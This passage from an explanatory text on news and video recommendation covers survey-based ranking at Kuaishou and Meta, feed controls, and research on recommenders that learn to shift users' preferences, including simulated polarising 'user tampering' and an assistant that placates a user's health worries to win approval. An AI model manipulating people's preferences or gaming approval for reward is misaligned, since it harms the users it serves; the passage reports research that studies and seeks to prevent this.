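*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In the study, 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 arranged a news feed for an imaginary person from a pool of 15 posts. Their feeds favoured more reliable sources than a feed ranked by total engagement and contained a similar mix of political views. But the researchers had deliberately balanced the pool, and people may choose a more balanced feed for an imaginary reader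 than for themselves. Milli and colleagues' result is the better guide to what people would pick for their own feeds.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say. People's survey answers commit them to nothing, may not predict what they do next, and may be what they think the researcher wants to hear. For example, someone who reads celebrity gossip every night may still say in a survey that they want more science.

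Participants' wish to look good could explain part of the Twitter result, since it sounds better to say that one doesn't want angry political posts. It can't easily explain all of it, because participants also asked for attacks on their opponents about as often as Twitter's ranking supplied them, which doesn't make them look good. Survey design can also reduce the problem. Kim and colleagues gave participants ten coins to divide among eight posts according to what they'd like in an ideal feed, so giving more coins to one post left fewer for the others. The same people had one minute to react to a similar set of posts. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but didn't react to them any more often. The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have one.

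People may also be poor judges of what they will enjoy. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers listed with the categories they clicked on. For 77% of readers, the list included the category they clicked most. But the average overlap between stated interests and most-clicked categories was only 0.23 on the Jaccard index, where 1 means identical lists. A service that showed people only the topics they listed would remove much of what they read. The lists were therefore incomplete, but not necessarily wrong, because readers may not have enjoyed the unlisted topics they clicked on. A direct test would be to ask people to predict how much they'd like each of several videos, show them all of the videos, and then ask how much they liked each one.

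A single survey also records only what people want when they answer it. Someone may want calm music on Monday morning and a favourite singer on Friday night, and both answers are true. Participants in the Twitter audit were asked about each post once, and the question was about what they want when they use Twitter in general. A service that relies on such answers needs to ask at different times of day and check how often people contradict themselves.

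These are good reasons not to treat survey answers as the truth about a person, but weaker reasons to prefer behaviour, which has some of the same faults. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people listened to songs on the researchers' own music player. Those told that the system relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected to receive recommendations at the end. Nearly half said that they do something similar on real services, and some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many of the same kind. A click can therefore be an attempt to influence recommendations as much as a sign of taste, and behaviour under one algorithm may not predict behaviour under the next.

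Platforms have far more data on users' behaviour than survey answers, and behaviour is better evidence of what users will do, but the answers are better evidence of whether it was worth doing. It therefore makes sense to use a small number of answers to find out which behaviours should count. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to raise satisfaction, a company can rely on session length as a measure. If those changes tend to lower satisfaction, the company should stop relying on it. Several large platforms go further and train models to predict survey answers for every item.

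### What it takes to steer a feed

Defenders of engagement can also argue that people who dislike what they see should stop responding to it, and the feed will adapt. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a person would have to think for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a person's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self determines how long they stay with it. The system is designed to maximise the total time they spend.

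Suppose someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. During work, a calm recommendation is worth 10 to them and one of the singer's songs is worth 8, but the singer keeps them listening for twice as long. Many other listeners want the singer, so the system recommends the singer by default. To change that, the person has to refuse a recommendation, giving up 8 now to gain 2 on each later one. Over five recommendations, accepting them all gives 5 × 8 = 40 and refusing the first gives 4 × 10 = 40, so refusing is better only for someone who looks more than five recommendations ahead.

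In general, the number is the value of the better item divided by the difference in value between the two. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the worker would have to look more than ten ahead. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one. People who don't look far enough ahead accept whatever keeps them engaged longest, so the system keeps recommending it.

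A button that signals disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, say a loss of 1 for the worker. In Shirali's solution, the worker presses it whenever the singer comes up but still listens about half the time. The first recommendation is then worth 3 on average (half of 8, minus 1) instead of nothing, and the break-even point falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

The calculation assumes that the system interprets every signal correctly and that users know how much they value their own choices. Real users have to guess what a button does, and many never use one. Low use of these controls is poor evidence that people are content, because people would also ignore them if adjusting their recommendations took more effort than it seemed to be worth.

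### Wanting to want something

Brown (2026) argues on philosophical grounds in *Recommended Selves* that better behavioural data would not solve the problem. Brown borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are for things such as a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are about one's own desires, such as wishing one didn't want the cigarette. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that choices alone can't reveal a person's underlying preferences. In Brown's example, an observer who sees someone light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

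Brown applies this to somebody who scrolls past one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it and want more, or it might have caught their eye even though they think such videos are a waste of time. They may also have hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse started talking to them. Each explanation calls for a different recommendation, but the log is the same in every case.

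The argument is convincing for reactions inside a feed but less so for behaviour in general. Setting a limit on one's own screen time is also behaviour, and it reveals a good deal about which desires a person would rather not act on. Brown cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their phone use and were still using those limits in the final weeks. But such acts are rare, and they show that someone wants less of an app, not what they'd like to see instead.

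To learn about users' second-order desires, meaning what they want to want, a service has to ask them, as Brown recommends, though the usual survey questions don't quite capture these desires either. Someone can truthfully answer that they want more gossip while wishing they didn't. Asking whether they'd like gossip to take up more or less of their week would come closer. Some people will have no answer until they hear the question. Brown imagines a frustrated lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she had always pictured herself practising law.

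Asking users before every recommendation could miss interests they have not yet recognised. Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it labelled "sapphic". She would probably not have requested that playlist beforehand. Brown suggests that services keep making such guesses but tell users about them, for instance by telling someone that they often respond to posts popular with a certain group and asking whether they want more.

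## Putting users' own judgments into the ranking

A service that wants to rank by people's answers has to rank a very large number of items using a small number of answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, the short-video company behind OneRec, attaches a one-question survey to about 0.5% of video views and that people respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Such surveys are still common. At a workshop for staff from seven large platforms, five of the platforms said they already used them, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

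### From one question to a score for every video

The service picks views at random and asks the viewer one question about the video. Random selection matters because the people who press feedback buttons unprompted are a small and unusual group. Meta has asked about skipped videos as well as watched ones, whereas Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Kuaishou's rule produces better-informed answers, but very few about videos people reject at once.

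Survey wording also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answer quite differently depending on whether they are asked if a post angers them or if it would anger others. They also said people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

People who answer surveys also differ from people who don't. Suppose an app puts its question to 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 occasional ones. Fifty heavy users answer and 30 say yes, while ten occasional users answer and two say yes. The raw figure is 32 out of 60, or 53%. Scaling each group up to 1,000 gives 600 and 200 yeses, or 40% overall. Engineers use the same inverse weighting on behavioural logs. This weighting can't correct for differences that the company doesn't record. If annoyed people answer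 more often than contented people of the same age, country and level of activity, the weighted figure is still too low.

Engineers then train a small model on the answers. Its inputs are mostly predictions that the ranking model already makes, so it has few weights to learn. Suppose it arrives at

survey score = −0.5 + 1 × chance of finishing + 10 × chance of a like − 20 × chance of "not interested"

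A celebrity clip with chances of 70%, 2% and 4% scores −0.4, which the logistic function turns into a 40% chance of a good answer. A repair guide with chances of 40%, 8% and 1% scores 0.5, which becomes 62%. The guide is therefore more likely to get a good answer, even though fewer people are likely to finish it. The drawback is that two videos with the same predicted behaviour get the same predicted answer unless the model has other information about them, so it can reproduce faults in the log.

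The predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Suppose half of all videos would get a yes, and a model with that correlation sorts them into a better and a worse half. About 60% of the videos in the better half would get a yes, compared with 40% in the worse half. The model is a poor guide to any single video, but someone who sees 1,000 videos from the better half gets about 600 good ones, instead of the 500 expected from a random selection.

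The prediction usually enters the value formula as one more term, which is how it lifted the bicycle guide above the parking argument in Ana's feed. Kuaishou's engineers worried that behaviour would swamp the answers, so they instead gave the answers a small set of separate parameters, which the main ranker can read but clicks and watch time can't alter. They then trained the main ranker on pairs of videos to favour the one with the better answer, a technique borrowed from chatbot training.

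The last step is an A/B test. Kuaishou ran one for seven days in two parts of its service. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in the first and 0.5% in the second, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Time in the app rose by 0.4% and 0.3%, and seven-day retention rose by 0.04% in both.

### The interest survey on Facebook Reels

Meta described a similar system for Facebook Reels in January 2026. Every day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. The company had previously inferred interests with simple rules. Of the videos those rules classed as matching someone's interests, 48.3% did so according to viewers' answers. A model based on the survey raised this precision to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%.

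Meta uses the predictions at two stages. In the final ranking, videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost and those with low predicted interest move down. During candidate retrieval, the predictions help revise each person's interest profile and train the models that search for videos. This earlier stage matters because the final ranking can't boost a niche video that retrieval missed.

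In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If 40% of ratings had been high before, a 5.4% rise would take the share to about 42%. The engagement increase is very large for a mature service, but Meta doesn't say in its summary which actions it counted or how long the test ran.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Meta trained the model on the same question it used to judge the result, so the ratings show that the model learned from its training.

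### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another Meta team, compared that question with two others. They ran each survey separately, collecting answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They then tested whether an answer about one video helped predict if the person would return to watch videos the next day. Their model already had 28 days of each person's history, as well as that day's activity.

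| Question | Answers | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Answers to it partly overlapped with answers to the other two. When the researchers averaged each person's answers by type of content, answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest. They correlated more strongly with "worth your time" for learning and do-it-yourself videos (0.69, against 0.55 for interest), and more strongly with interest for celebrities, technology and fashion (0.65, against 0.51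 for "worth your time").

Five percentage points is a large gain from one answer about one video. Some of it may reflect the person's habits rather than the video, since someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say they are likely to return after almost any clip. The 28 days of history should account for part of that habit, but perhaps not all of it.

To use the answers in ranking, the team trained a model to predict the chance that someone would say "likely" or "very likely", leaving out neutral answers. If the predicted chance is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus. If it is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty that grows with the distance from 0.38. Videos between the two thresholds keep their original scores. For example, if the bonus is 0.10 and the penalty is half the distance, a video with a score of 0.60 and a chance of 0.80 rises to 0.70, while one with a score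 of 0.65 and a chance of 0.20 falls to 0.56. The team set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosts would be correct, but accepted 60% for demotions. About four in ten demoted videos would have got a good answer, though those close to the threshold lose very little.

A 14-day experiment on a video feed gave these results:

| Measure | Change | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | +0.004% to +0.056% |
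| Communication activity | +0.052% | +0.013% to +0.091% |
| Likes | +0.169% | +0.069% to +0.269% |
| Skips | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
| "Not interested" presses | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825% | −0.900% to −0.750% |

Bakhshi and colleagues also call these changes percentage points, but sessions per user isn't a percentage, so they seem more likely to be relative changes. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, a 0.03% increase is about one extra session a year. The fall in complaints is much larger and more certain. It is also better evidence that users preferred the new feed, because the published results include no survey answers.

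### Is coming back a benefit?

Both Meta teams counted retention among their main measures of success, and Bakhshi and colleagues preferred their question because it predicts whether users return. A survey chosen that way may just help the company pursue an aim it already had more effectively. Of the three questions, "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to asking about benefit, but it did not improve predictions of who would return, so a company that kept only the questions that predict return would drop it.

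Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop report, gave the best reply to this worry in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He argued that people who keep returning to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this argument, because in it the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But a viewer in that model can lose three-quarters of the benefit and still come back.

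I think Stray's argument holds for return over years and not for return tomorrow.

Cunningham and colleagues recount, from leaked documents and later reporting, that Facebook once removed many of its quality signals, such as those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active, so the change would have passed a 14-day test despite the later loss. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that their results don't establish longer-run value, although they promise it in their subtitle. Moehring and colleagues propose 12-month holdout groups, which would at least detect some of these slow losses.

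The Reels result also weakens the case for choosing a survey question by how well its answers predict whether users return. Answers about interest barely helped to predict who would come back, yet Meta reports that ranking by predicted interest raised retention. Both can be true, because predicting which people will return is different from predicting which videos would bring them back. A company could therefore train its ranking on answers to "worth your time" and keep the change only if retention stays above a set limit. Facebook tried that question on political content in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

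Companies can have other motives for choosing a survey question. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". To judge a survey-trained feed, outsiders would need to know which questions the company tried and dropped, and what it means by satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a later test that used Kuaishou's survey-trained ranker as a baseline. The test's "user satisfaction metrics" are retention, viewing and actions such as likes, and don't include survey answers.

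### Buttons and settings

Users can also give a service direct instructions, but few do. On most platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of people used any ranking control apart from following accounts. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more prominent.

Defaults make a large difference. A 2021 internal Meta document compared two ways of letting people hide like counts. When the counts were visible by default, 0.72% of people hid them. When they were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden and the rest turned them back on. Low use of a setting therefore doesn't prove that people can't find it, but laws that require a choice of feeds will achieve little if hardly anyone switches from the default.

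A "not interested" button can improve the ranking for everyone even if few people press it. Facebook found in 2022 that negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones, but it used signals such as taps on the X in the corner of a post to train a model that predicts dislike. Adding that prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. People also hide or report posts to make an opponent's posts less visible, so some platforms cap the influence of these signals.

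The person who pressed the button may notice little change. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, cite earlier research that found negative feedback on YouTube had limited impact. A single press is also ambiguous. If Ana rejects a gaming clip, the system has to infer whether she objects to that game, that presenter or gaming in general, and she can't tell what it inferred.

### Feeds described in words

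With language models, users can state the general wish instead. Ana could write "more science facts, fewer gaming clips", and a model could compare each video with her description. But people often don't know exactly what they want until they see examples, and their wishes change. Setting up a feed also takes effort, and Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of users build a custom feed on platforms that allow it.

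Their own system, Compass, is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets users do this work gradually as they browse. A language model expands each wish into a short list of matching kinds of video. The extension reads the titles, descriptions and thumbnails of upcoming videos before Ana reaches them, and removes the gaming clips. If it is unclear whether a video counts as a science fact, the extension asks her and updates the list. If she dislikes a clip, it may suggest a new preference.

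Ana's behaviour still influences YouTube's recommendations, so Compass also has to counteract it. When fewer than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match her wish for science, the extension searches for science videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If YouTube's recommendations are slow to change, Compass inserts science videos directly into her feed.

Fifteen people tried the system in a ten-day study, with up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used Compass. The other seven could also write preferences, and the system made an automatic adjustment when they created one, but for later adjustments they had to leave the feed and press a button.

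| Average per person | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching "see more" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The share of matching videos partly measures whether Compass works as designed, since it kept searching for such videos and the manual version didn't. The refinements are better evidence of how people behave. The seven people using the manual version made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot the system existed. Compass users made most of their refinements inside the feed.

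The two groups' feeds did not differ significantly in diversity, but with 15 participants, recruited through personal contacts, the study could have detected only a large difference. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw or in whether they felt their time was well spent, but Compass users felt more in control. A platform that adopted the idea could change its own ranking directly instead of using fake likes.

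### Answers collected over months

All these methods collect judgments about single videos or topics, but a feed's effect on someone's life may depend on thousands of posts. Academics arranged to study this with Meta on Facebook, and described the plan in WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better* before the experiment began. Over three months, paid volunteers would repeatedly answer the same survey about experiences such as spending time with friends online and getting good advice. The researchers would then model how the sources and topics in each person's feed related to their answers. In a second run, Facebook would choose the posts that the model predicted would lead to the best answers over time.

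The second run is essential because only a change to the feed can show whether seeing good advice makes people feel better supported or whether having good friends explains both. Someone with kind, knowledgeable friends will see more good advice and also feel better supported, but showing similar posts to a lonelier person might not help.

The effects may be too small to detect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 for 0.01 SD. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to evaluate its "meaningful social interactions" formula and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the formula and a group kept off it for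 six months. Answers to questions about support from friends should be easier to shift, because those questions are narrower.

The academics do not appear to have published any results. Their agreement with Meta guarantees them a scientific publication and, if the project is stopped, the freedom to say why.

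## Detecting whether the system changes what people want

Clicks and survey answers record what a person wants at the time, which the feed may already have influenced. Suppose Ana had no interest in home renovation in January. Her app showed her a few renovation videos, and by June she watches one every evening and truthfully says she wants more. If the recommendations caused the change, it is a preference shift. The shift would improve engagement, retention and survey results, and it may be good for Ana if she has found a hobby. But a shift that does her no good could improve the same measures.

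### Why planning ahead can reward changing the user

Suppose a system makes ten recommendations to one person, each of which is either news or outrage (posts written to make people angry). The person clicks on news 50% of the time. They click on outrage 40% of the time at first, but 80% of the time once they have seen one such post. A system that maximises clicks on the next recommendation alone shows news every time, because 50% is higher than 40%, and gets 5 clicks on average. A system that maximises total clicks over all ten recommendations shows outrage every time. It gets fewer clicks on the first recommendation, but averages 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6 clicks in total.

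A recommender system can change what people want without anyone intending it. Engineers can use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to raise the total number of clicks over a series of recommendations. The training favours whichever series earned the most clicks, which may be one that makes people angrier or changes their tastes. The program can find such a series without representing anger or taste.

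*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a system can change a person's preferences once, permanently. If the system can get more reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, it will always cause the change, because any loss occurs once and the gain recurs at every later step. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points by showing him one. He then becomes a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. Its total returns to zero with the second and is positive from the third.

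Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose news gets a click 50% of the time and a misleading headline gets one 60% of the time, but the person then trusts the feed less and clicks on only 30% of whatever follows. Over ten items, a one-step system shows the headline and gets an average of 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.3 clicks, whereas a system that plans ahead shows news and gets 5. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that look further ahead.

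A system designed to look one step ahead may also end up acting as if it planned further. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained simple programs to maximise only their immediate reward in a game. A program that cooperated lost half a point now and gained a full point in the next round. The programs almost never cooperated, as intended. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups of copies, the programs often cooperated, because this selection favoured copies that were benefiting from their own earlier choices. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but a recommender that showed outrage now to get more clicks later would follow the same pattern. A company that keeps whichever ranking model had the best monthly figures is selecting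 by hand in a similar way.

The researchers also simulated a news service in which each article increased people's interest in its topic, and people who disliked the top article used the service less. Selection among copies of the program made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed both people's interests and the mix of users faster. Detecting preference shifts therefore requires following the same people over time, since the average taste on a service can also change when people with other tastes leave. To prevent each program from benefiting from its own earlier influence, the researchers rotated it among different groups of users. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

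### A system that learned to polarise its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a system that manipulates people's opinions through its recommendations to raise long-term engagement. They call tampering "learnable" if the system can affect people's preferences and would gain by doing so. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can check this in a simulation by switching off the effect and training the system again, but they can't switch it off on a real service.

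Their simulated system recommended 30 political articles to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Following some research on social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make people keener on their own side's articles. A moderately left-wing user, for example, started with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, 25% on a centrist one and 10% on a right-wing one.

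The system learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly tested left-wing users with left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked more often than before. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists, whose tastes the system could not shift in this simulation, got articles that suited them.

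A much simpler rule did about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then stayed with whichever source had the highest click rate. A platform might therefore lose little by avoiding tampering. But it can't rely on training to produce the harmless strategy when two strategies earn similar rewards, because repeated training runs consistently produced the polarising one. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so their experiment is evidence that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect, but not that real people react as strongly.

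### Predicting a shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to check a new system before anyone uses it:

1. Collect past recommendation lists and the item each person chose from each list.
2. Train a model to estimate each person's preferences at each step. Nobody can observe these directly, so the method assumes that the better an item fits a person's preferences, the more likely they are to choose it. The model looks for preferences that would explain the next choice.
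3. Let the new system make recommendations to simulated people. The model predicts each choice and the preferences that follow, and the process repeats.
4. Work out what the same people would want under a baseline judged safe. The researchers use two baselines: the preferences people started with, and those they would develop with a random feed.
5. Measure the distance, meaning how much less people would value the recommended items if they had the baseline preferences.
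6. Train the system to raise engagement while penalising it for the distance.

In the ten-round example, outrage gets 7.6 clicks from the person whose preferences have changed. With their original preferences, they would have clicked on only 4 of the ten posts (10 × 0.4), so the distance is 3.6. The distance for news is zero. If the penalty equals the distance, outrage scores 4 and news scores 5, so the system goes back to news. A weaker penalty also works if it subtracts more than 0.72 clicks for each click of distance (2.6 ÷ 3.6).

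The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because only there could they compare the estimated preferences with the true ones. The table gives the total value of the recommendations when judged by three sets of preferences:

| System | Users' current preferences | Their initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
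| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead had the highest engagement because it pushed nearly everyone towards the same preferences, and users with those preferences were easy to engage in the simulation. Its recommendations were worth nothing when judged by users' initial preferences. The one-step system pushed people in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. It reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised planner and by 8% compared with the one-step system, although the paper calls the loss slight.

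These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change, which no company has. When the researchers used the learned model both to train and to judge the systems, it still ranked the penalised system higher, but it scored the unpenalised one too highly, giving it a total of 7.17 over the three measures when the true figure was 3.36. A company could therefore use such a model to compare two systems, but not to conclude that either is safe.

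The researchers deliberately designed the simulation so that a system that plans ahead would gain by changing what people want, and they write that nobody has yet measured how much this happens in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research centre, nevertheless announced that the study had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences".

### Which shifts are bad?

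A penalty on every departure from a baseline also penalises changes people may welcome, such as learning to enjoy jazz. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that knowing what caused a shift doesn't show whether the person welcomes it. That depends on their second-order desires, meaning what they want to want, which Brown says a service has to ask about. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so a recipe feed that changed this taste would cause a preference shift that person would welcome. People also care how their preferences change. They may be glad to acquire a taste through practice or new knowledge but resent acquiring the same taste through pressure they never agreed to.

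One possible baseline is what a person would have come to want without a recommender. Nobody can observe this for an individual user, but a randomly chosen group without the feed can provide an average. This baseline is also a poor standard of what is good for people. Someone might have taken up gambling without a feed, and a language-learning app is meant to take people further than they would get alone.

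Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose a random feed as a practical, rough approximation to a person who could see everything available and decide freely. But a random feed also influences people, so whether a plan is acceptable can depend on what people post. If half of the posts in the ten-round example are outrage, a random feed soon exposes almost everyone to it. With the preferences people would then have, the outrage plan is still worth 7.2 clicks, so it stays well ahead of news even with the full penalty. If only one post in twenty is outrage, the plan is worth 4.8 clicks, which is less than news.

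Judging the system by a person's later approval seems more respectful, but it gives the system the most freedom to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that calming her worries about health leads to more satisfaction than encouraging better habits. She ends up happily eating fast food and approves of the help, though she would have been horrified at the start. Language models trained on users' approval raise the same problem.

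Using only a person's initial preferences removes the system's reward for winning their approval later, but it can trap them. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer even if he begins to have doubts. It can also make people miserable. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his initial preference would push him into it and keep him there.

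The 2024 paper compares eight such standards and finds faults in all of them. The most cautious lets a system act only if every version of the person that could result would prefer that action to inaction. Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer want opposite things, so in his case this standard might rule out every action.

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent in advance, much as film ratings warn viewers what a film contains. An app might tell Ana that people who watch a few renovation videos often end up watching them every day, and ask if that is all right. This requires knowing the effect of the app's recommendations, which the simulations are meant to estimate. A system might also learn to change what people want to want, although such desires are usually more stable than everyday tastes.

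Asking people beforehand still avoids the main weakness of later approval, because the system has not yet influenced their answers. A company could use the baselines to identify large shifts, then describe them to people who haven't used the new system and ask whether they would welcome such changes.

### Evidence from real platforms

In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021), Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook modelled people who drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them and away from those that don't. They proved that even a mild drift continues indefinitely unless someone intervenes. In their simulations, the chance that a person liked an item moved towards either 100% or zero, and the effect was stronger when the recommendations were less random. Harmful content could spread in this way even when it was rare, if a person had some initial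 liking for it.

They also ran an experiment on a large video service. For people who consistently saw many videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed, the system ranked such videos lower. These people then saw fewer of them, and their overall engagement rose by 2%. The feed had evidently been showing them so many that even engagement suffered. It may have amplified a mild taste, or it may have overestimated their interest from the start, because people may click on such videos even when they don't much enjoy them. The demotion raised engagement whichever explanation is right, but the experiment can't distinguish between them because it measured only what people saw and did.

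The "sleep reminder" experiment that raised late-night viewing by 14.75% shows in more detail how users and an algorithm affect each other. Luo published the results in 2026, but the campaign ran for eight days in spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one had appeared in their feed. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

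The boost changed at most one of the 400 videos a typical user is shown each day. Yet total use rose by 2.18% during the campaign and remained about 1% higher for the next six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Judging from the logs, the algorithm appears to have changed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the treatment group than in the control group, and books a 2.4% smaller share. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in celebrity fans' feeds. People's responses changed too, with the treatment group watching a larger proportion of the videos they were shown in almost every category.

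Luo argues that the system had underestimated people's interest in celebrities and was correcting its estimate. If so, people's tastes stayed the same and the system became better at matching them. The campaign did not target live streams, and viewing of them did not change, so people had probably not become more attached to the app in general.

If this explanation is right, the recommendations should have changed most for the people the system had most to learn about. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone was better off, and it is doubtful that extra viewing late at night benefits people.

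A platform could test whether tastes have changed by showing both groups the same videos, chosen without regard to anyone's history. Many services already have suitable data because they fill a few slots at random for exploration. If the treatment group reacts differently to the random videos, its tastes have probably changed. If the two groups react alike, the difference in their viewing more likely comes from the algorithm.

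*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) looks for trends in how hard Amazon's book recommendations make it for people to change their preferences, a quantity called Barrier-to-Exit. But researchers outside the company can see only a biased fraction of the data the recommender uses. Readers' habits and the range of books on sale also change over the years, so even a clear trend would be weak evidence of manipulation.

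The simulations show that a system can learn to change people to increase engagement, but neither field experiment establishes that a deployed system has done so. This is a realistic possibility because large platforms use reinforcement learning for recommendations. There is also evidence of lasting influence, for example on whom X users follow, but a feed can influence people without having learned that doing so increases engagement.

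A company could test for this directly by randomly assigning one group of users to a system that plans ahead and another to a system that looks only one step ahead. After a year, it would compare how the two groups react to the same randomly chosen videos. If the first group's tastes had moved further, and towards material that keeps people watching longer, planning ahead would be the likely cause.

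## Testing effects on political opinion and division

Several teams have tested whether feeds change political attitudes by altering the feeds of randomly chosen people and questioning them days, weeks or months later. Most measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. Participants rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 30 has a gap of 45 degrees. This is different from measuring opinions on policy, because a feed could change someone's view of immigration without changing how they feel about people who disagree.

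### Three ways to run the experiment

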